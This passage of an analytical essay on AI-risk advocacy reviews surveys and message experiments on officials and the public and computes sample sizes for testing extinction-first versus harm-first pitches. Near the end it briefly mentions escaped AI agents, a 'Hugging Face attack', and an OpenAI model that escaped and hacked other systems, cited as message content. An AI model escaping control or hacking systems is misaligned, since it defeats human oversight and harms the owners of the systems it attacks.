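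In a larger survey, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) questioned 524 county, town and city officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, before and after ChatGPT's release. Across the two years, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance over the coming decades, 69% expected more misinformation, and 63% expected it to worsen mental health. Around a quarter didn't know how it would affect the chance of a war between great powers. Most of these officials already expected several of the harms that a harm-first advocate would describe, but were less sure about a danger closer to catastrophe.

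Their views changed quickly. The share who thought government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* cautions that other events that year could have contributed, but whatever the cause, the shift was far larger than an advocate could expect from rewording an email. About half of the officials said they didn't feel informed enough to make decisions about AI.

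As far as is known, that survey has had no third wave, but a small poll of Ohio's legislators from March 2026 is more recent. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports that 73% of the Democrats who answered wanted federal regulation and 7% wanted state regulation, while 28% of the Republicans wanted federal and 40% wanted state. Only 40 members responded, and the percentages fit 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so that 7% is one person. If the pattern is real, it's awkward for President Trump, who had signed an order against state AI laws three months earlier. It would also mean an advocate in Ohio could lose the support of members of either party by asking for action from the wrong level of government, whichever danger the advocate described.

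### How large a direct test would have to be

Suppose an AI safety group wants to compare the two pitches on state legislators. It writes two emails with the same sender, subject line, length and request. One opens with extinction and the other with a child harmed by a chatbot. The group sends each version to a random half of the offices and counts how many click a link to read more. The number of offices needed in each half is approximately

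n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true click rates of the two emails. The figure 7.85 comes from two conventional choices: a 5% risk of announcing a difference when none exists, and an 80% chance of detecting one that does. The formula assumes that offices respond independently and don't show each other their emails.

If the harm-first email gets the 3.2% click rate that Purtle and colleagues recorded and the extinction-first email gets 4.2%, the sum in brackets is 0.0712. Multiplying that by 7.85 and dividing by 0.01 squared gives about 5,600 offices in each half, or 11,200 in all, but the United States has only 7,383 state legislators.

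| Click rate of the harm-first email | Click rate of the extinction-first email | Offices needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2% | 3.7% | about 41,800 |
| 3.2% | 4.2% | about 11,200 |
| 3.2% | 4.7% | about 5,300 |
| 3.2% | 5.2% | about 3,150 |

A trial that included every state legislator could reliably detect a difference of about 1.25 percentage points or more, a relative increase of 39%. The Schiffs found an increase of only 34% when they compared a story with an email that contained little about AI. Two serious warnings about AI would probably differ by less than that, so the trial could easily miss a real difference between them. The same relative difference would be easier to detect if more people clicked.

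Stricter measures of response require even larger samples. In the child maltreatment trial, about 0.3% of offices requested a consultation. If the group counted these requests, it would need some 15,600 offices to detect even an opening that doubled the rate. Preventing legislators from comparing emails also makes effects harder to detect. Purtle and colleagues did this by giving every legislator in a state the same version, which left them with 50 states to compare. After allowing for similarities within states, they could reliably detect an email's effect only if it multiplied the odds of a response by more than six.

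The group would need even more offices to learn whether a pitch works better with one policy than with another. It could ask half the offices that receive each opening for binding regulation and the other half for a ban on superintelligence. But detecting whether the extinction opening helps the ban more than it helps the regulation takes about four times as many offices as detecting an equally large effect of the opening alone.

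A trial in meetings would need fewer lawmakers, because many more people say yes there. By the same formula, it would take about 760 briefings to detect that a different opening lowered the share who sign after a ControlAI briefing from 48.5% to 38.5%, and about 180 to detect a drop to 28.5%. If ControlAI's advisers had chosen their opening at random in each of their roughly 160 British meetings, they could by now detect a very large difference between the two pitches, but not a moderate one.

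Researchers have already measured outcomes closer to what advocates want. Adam Zelizer, interviewed in Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, gave randomly chosen legislators in a Southern state information about bills and looked at whether their positions changed. The trial in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* sent state legislative offices up to 75 emails over 13 months and examined how legislators used research in their public statements. A year of messages resembles lobbying much more than a single email does, and it would let a campaign find out whether an alarmed legislator stays interested.

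Some advocates might object to taking part. García Martínez and Soares both think it wrong to hide the fear of extinction from lawmakers, so neither is likely to give half of them a briefing that leaves it out. Both versions could instead include the child and the extinction warning, in opposite orders. The briefings would then be nearly the same, so lawmakers' responses would probably differ less, and detecting the difference would take more meetings.

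## Tests of AI risk messages on the public

Even a lawmaker who is worried about AI has to decide how much time to give it. An MP who gets two letters a year about superintelligence and two hundred about a post office closure will probably spend more time on the post office. Advocates therefore also need to know which messages make voters write letters, and researchers have tested several messages on the public in Britain and the United States.

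Most people say they want AI regulated if a pollster asks, but few bring it up themselves. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, written by a founder, cites a figure of 89% for the share of British people who want an independent AI regulator with real powers. *On the Razor's Edge* (Seismic Foundation, 2025) surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, according to *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, whose lead author works at the foundation. Philip Trippenbach and his co-authors argue that when an issue has low salience, meaning that people judge it less important than other issues, officials and organised interests mostly settle the policy. The founder similarly argues that money wins policy fights that attract little attention, while votes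 win those that attract more.

### Do extinction warnings crowd out other worries?

Critics of the 2023 extinction statement said talk of doomsday would distract people from harms already happening. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim on 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

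Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about AI's immediate dangers or five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

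The table shows the effect of the existential headlines. The last column gives the probability of a result at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for testing many hypotheses at once. By convention, a figure below 0.05 counts as evidence of an effect.

| What participants rated | Month and scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
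| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

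Reading five headlines about extinction made people slightly more worried about extinction, by about 6 or 7% of the length of the five-point scale. The headlines mostly raised worries about immediate harms too, if they affected them at all. The exception was a drop of 0.42 in May, when people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they occurred. This could be a contrast effect, since a biased hiring program seems less serious when compared with human extinction. But the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it disappeared in June with a larger sample.

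*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concluded from the experiment that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich (2025) that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Her wording fits the evidence better. A participant can give every danger the highest rating, but newspapers have limited space and legislative committees have limited time. Lajoie and Sridhar's complaints about distraction concerned institutions as well as people, and nobody has tested whether extinction warnings displace other issues on a committee's agenda.

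The finding is still useful to an adviser who has half an hour with an MP, because mentioning extinction probably won't make the MP care less about how chatbots affect children.

Participants also rated existential harms as less likely than immediate ones but about equal in impact, which should concern advocates who lead with extinction. Researchers who fear extinction often reason that even a small chance of it deserves attention because the loss would be so large. This argument won't persuade people who see the impact of human extinction as similar to that of misinformation, at least not after they have read only a few headlines.

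### Which harms make British people act

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, set out to learn which AI harms move people to act. In the Lab's funding request on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its director described a "mobilization gap" between the many people concerned about AI and the few who act on that concern.

The Lab ran its trial in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. It preregistered the trial, recording its plans in advance, and assigned participants at random. Participants read about AI harms, and the Lab measured their willingness to act. On the resulting index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports these scores but not the formula used to calculate them.

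The Lab probably set its strongest result, for environmental harm, to 100 and scored the others relative to it. The last score almost certainly doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act on extinction, because the 100 would then mean that every participant was willing to act on environmental harm, which is implausible. On a relative scale, the meaning of 14 depends on what the Lab counted as zero. Each row of this table is an invented result that would produce scores of 100 and 14.

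| What zero on the index stands for | Willing to act after reading about the environment | Willing to act after reading about extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody willing to act | 50% | 7% |
| A control group in which 20% are willing | 50% | 24.2% |
| A control group in which 20% are willing | 25% | 20.7% |

In the top row, extinction is a very ineffective message. In the bottom row, the two messages are only about four percentage points apart, and neither has much effect. The Lab may have averaged several answers into one score, in which case neither number would be a percentage of people. The ranking suggests that advocates should not open a public campaign in Britain with extinction, but it doesn't show how many supporters they would lose by doing so.

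The trial also measured behavior. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants, at least 867 people, had signed a real petition for AI regulation. The founder's account doesn't include the key figure for this debate, which is how many signed after reading about extinction compared with the other harms. Even with that breakdown, small differences would be hard to detect. The Lab's proposal planned for eight groups. If the final trial kept that number, each group had about 430 people, enough to reliably detect only differences in signing rates of about eight percentage points or more.

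The founder reports that anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and that people were also more willing to act on harms happening now and on harms to others they felt responsible for. Extinction warnings tend to produce fear, and people need someone to blame before they get angry. Sanders blamed "AI oligarchs", though that makes the message less appealing to conservatives. The link between anger and action could also run the other way, because people already inclined to sign petitions may be quicker to get angry.

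To show that the ranking holds outside surveys, the founder compares two campaigns. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew around 300 people. A petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures, and the project was abandoned. But travelling to a march takes much more effort than signing a petition, and the Pennsylvanians were contesting a nearby decision that they could realistically change. Campaigns against superintelligence rarely have a demand that is as local and achievable.

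People can worry a great deal about a problem without acting on it, and jobs are a good example. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reported that seven in ten people in Britain were worried about AI's economic effects, and six in ten thought it would eliminate more jobs than it created. Yet jobs scored only 58 in the Lab's trial. One reason may be that people in the King's study were somewhat less concerned about their own jobs than about jobs in general. American focus groups described in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* suggest another reason. Participants cared a great deal about losing work but saw retraining as their own responsibility, and rarely thought of raising the issue with a politician.

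### Eighteen messages in competition

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 for the other main comparison. They wrote eighteen messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered fifteen questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the strongest and the weakest of the four. This method, called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, prevents respondents from rating every message highly. It scores each message by how often people picked it as strongest or weakest.

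Messages about jobs ranked first, and those about children also did very well. Existential risk had the lowest average and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups of respondents, although people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth of six. Messages about weapons of mass destruction fell in the middle and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. This suggests that advocates who prefer to talk about catastrophic risk, as Wiener did with SB 1047, may find a disaster short of extinction an easier subject, particularly with the right.

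MaxDiff ranks messages against each other but doesn't measure whether any of them works. The ranking could be the same whether all eighteen messages would lead people to write to Congress or none would. The researchers told respondents to think about what would make them sign a petition or contact a representative, but nobody had to do either. People can be poor judges of what will motivate them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a study in which people said that gentle, polite climate messages would motivate them. When the study tested messages on 350,000 people on social media, urgent instructions and pictures of local flooding worked better.

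Three messages are also a small sample of what one could say on a theme. One of the mental health messages read "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Respondents disliked it so much that it lowered the theme's average, which would otherwise have been about zero. A clumsy sentence about extinction could also have lowered the average for existential risk, but that theme did poorly in nearly every group, so wording probably doesn't explain the whole result.

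The two studies found different winning themes partly because they tested different messages. Trippenbach's team offered no message about the environment, which came top in Britain, while the Lab's trial didn't cover children and AI companions, according to the founder. Jobs won in America but came well behind the environment in Britain, and extinction was the only theme that performed badly in both studies.

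The authors had some stake in the result. Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which uses media campaigns to build public concern about AI. Jai Bhambra works for Blue State, a campaign agency, and Rowan Emslie for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Organisations that run campaigns benefit from a finding that the public responds to the right campaign. But the authors accept that AI could cause extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want that message to fail.

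### Why people might not respond to extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* offers three psychological reasons for the public's indifference to extinction, one of which is that people avoid thinking about their own deaths. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defensive and more attached to their existing beliefs, so a slogan like "everyone dies" may attract attention and then meet resistance.

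The paper also cites exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling. A quantity that doubles every month is nearly 17 million times larger after two years, which hardly anyone would guess. A story in which AI improves AI until people lose control of it may therefore feel unrealistic even to an educated listener.

Their remaining explanation is the self-reference effect, in which people remember information better and engage with it more when they can connect it to their own lives. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, but most parents can imagine a withdrawn teenager talking to a chatbot at night.

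The message test does not show whether these explanations are right. Respondents only chose between sentences, so the test could not establish whether those who rejected the extinction message were afraid of death or bad at estimating growth. The paper calls its use of the theories "inferential" and acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence about AI.

Some of their own evidence fits poorly with the idea that people avoid thinking about death. They note that Google searches for "AI suicide" jumped after news coverage of the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, and that searches for "AI regulation", previously near zero, rose in August 2025 along with coverage of Raine's case. Those stories were also about death, and people paid attention to them. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also did better than messages about extinction. They attribute the success of *The Day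 After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that moved public opinion, to the millions of viewers who remembered bombed cities. On that account, personal experience is the important factor and avoidance of death explains little.

A simpler possibility is that most people think extinction is unlikely, as participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did, and don't see what they could do about it. The founder also mentions powerlessness, writing that a disaster with no survivors leaves nobody to rescue.

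The best tactic depends on which explanation is right. If people reject extinction warnings because they can't bear thinking about death, better evidence won't help, and advocates should talk to the public about something else. If people find extinction improbable, incidents like the Hugging Face attack could change their minds. If people feel powerless, advocates should pair the warning with a small, clear task, much as García Martínez found with parliamentarians. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could give everyone the same extinction warning, then add evidence of a recent incident for some people, a specific request for others, and both for the rest.

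### Has fear of losing control of AI fallen?

Two accounts of public opinion that cite the Seismic Foundation contradict each other. Its founder writes that Seismic found concern about loss of control had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which two Seismic employees co-wrote, describes concern as "holding steady" at around 60% in various polls.

The fall must come from comparing Seismic's survey with another poll, because the survey was a single round of interviews in June 2025. The Seismic Foundation announcement doesn't mention a fall, but reports that 60% of respondents were concerned about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about mass unemployment.

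The claim of stability has a similar weakness. For its earlier figure, the paper cites the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* (2023), a poll in nine countries that included Canada, Italy and Japan, which Seismic did not survey. Because the two polls covered different sets of countries, their percentages could be similar by chance.

Question wording alone could create a drop as large as the one the founder describes. AI Impacts, a research group that collects surveys about AI, lists an older American poll in which 67% of people were concerned about AI "becoming uncontrollable", but only 51% believed that "humans won't be able to control AI", a gap of 16 points between two similar statements. The figure falls further when people have to say which risks are greatest. In CDEI's *Public Attitudes to Data and AI*, a British survey from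 the same government centre, 34% named humans losing control of AI, making it the third most common answer. Comparing the 67% with the 34% would suggest a collapse in concern that may never have happened. There is no evidence that the founder's figures arose this way, but until someone produces the two original questions, an advocate shouldn't repeat either trend to a lawmaker.

Surveys that ask the same question repeatedly are better evidence, and they show concern about AI rising. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reported that the share of British people naming AI as a top threat to human survival rose by ten points after six years of tracking. *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence wave 2* found that Americans worried more about AI in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023. It also found that people worried about catastrophe and practical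 harms at the same time, which agrees with Hoes and Gilardi.

The public seemed even more pessimistic in 2026, though the polls mostly asked about other topics. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%. In Britain, RAi UK (2026) surveyed 2,055 adults in June and concluded that people were becoming more cautious about AI. The same month, Futurion (2026), working with Seismic, reported that Swedes expected AI to make war, crime, unemployment and disinformation worse within five years. They were more pessimistic than people in Seismic's five countries had been in 2025, but it is hard to say whether the later date or the different country explains the gap.

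All of these polls came before the autumn's warnings about escaped agents and the bills to ban superintelligence. No later poll seems to have repeated an earlier question about extinction or loss of control, so it is still unknown whether the Hugging Face attack changed public opinion as sharply as American local officials' opinions changed in the year ChatGPT came out.

### Persuading an MP and persuading the public

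The result that extinction is the weakest message for the public doesn't conflict with the result that nearly half of the parliamentarians ControlAI briefed went on to sign a statement about it, because the two cases had almost nothing in common except the word "extinction".

Each participant in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments read five headlines with a few lines under each, while a parliamentarian can raise objections with ControlAI's advisers and hear their answers. If people reject extinction warnings because extinction sounds improbable, a long conversation can address that doubt in a way a headline can't. Parliamentarians who agree to meet are probably also more curious than most.

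MPs can also do more about the danger than voters can, such as proposing amendments. An extinction warning may therefore make an MP feel responsible, even when it makes voters feel helpless.

Some officials also see the danger differently from the public. IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most respondents expected systems close to human-level general intelligence within a few years, with superintelligence soon after. They were very confident that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. According to IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, they answered before the recent security incidents involving AI models, so those incidents don't explain their alarm. The sample is small and consists of specialists, so a backbencher who works mainly on housing may think more like the public. But when an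 adviser starts with extinction, the official will sometimes already share that concern.

Average scores can also hide the few people who do respond. If an extinction warning moved one in a thousand voters in a constituency of 70,000 to write to their MP, the MP would get 70 letters, but the warning would look useless in a survey of a thousand people. Seismic tried to find likely letter-writers by sorting respondents into twenty groups and picking out five that combined concern about AI with a habit of civic action. It estimates that one of these, the "World Guardians", includes 31.2 million people across the five countries. Members tend to vote, sign petitions and worry about climate change, and some already think about existential risk from AI alongside other global threats. A message about extinction might do much better with them than with everybody else.

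Still, persuading parliamentarians in private has limits that public support could remove, since a minister who ignores a list of backbenchers may find it harder to ignore their voters. The founder plans to discuss extinction with parliamentarians and concrete harms with the public. García Martínez's objection to changing the message for different audiences applies to this plan, because parliamentarians hear public campaigns too.

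A message that moves from concrete harms to extinction might avoid this. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports a test in which American conservatives and liberals used a dial to register their reactions as they listened to messages. The narrative that worked with both groups began with jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy. It moved on to the OpenAI model that escaped and hacked others, then to people using AI to cause catastrophes or seize control, and finally to AI threatening humanity by itself. It ended with requests for government testing, incident reports, a kill switch and stronger export controls. These are all milder than a ban on superintelligence, so the result doesn't show that the listeners would support one. It does suggest that both conservatives and liberals will listen to a warning about AI threatening humanity if it comes after several things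 they already believe.
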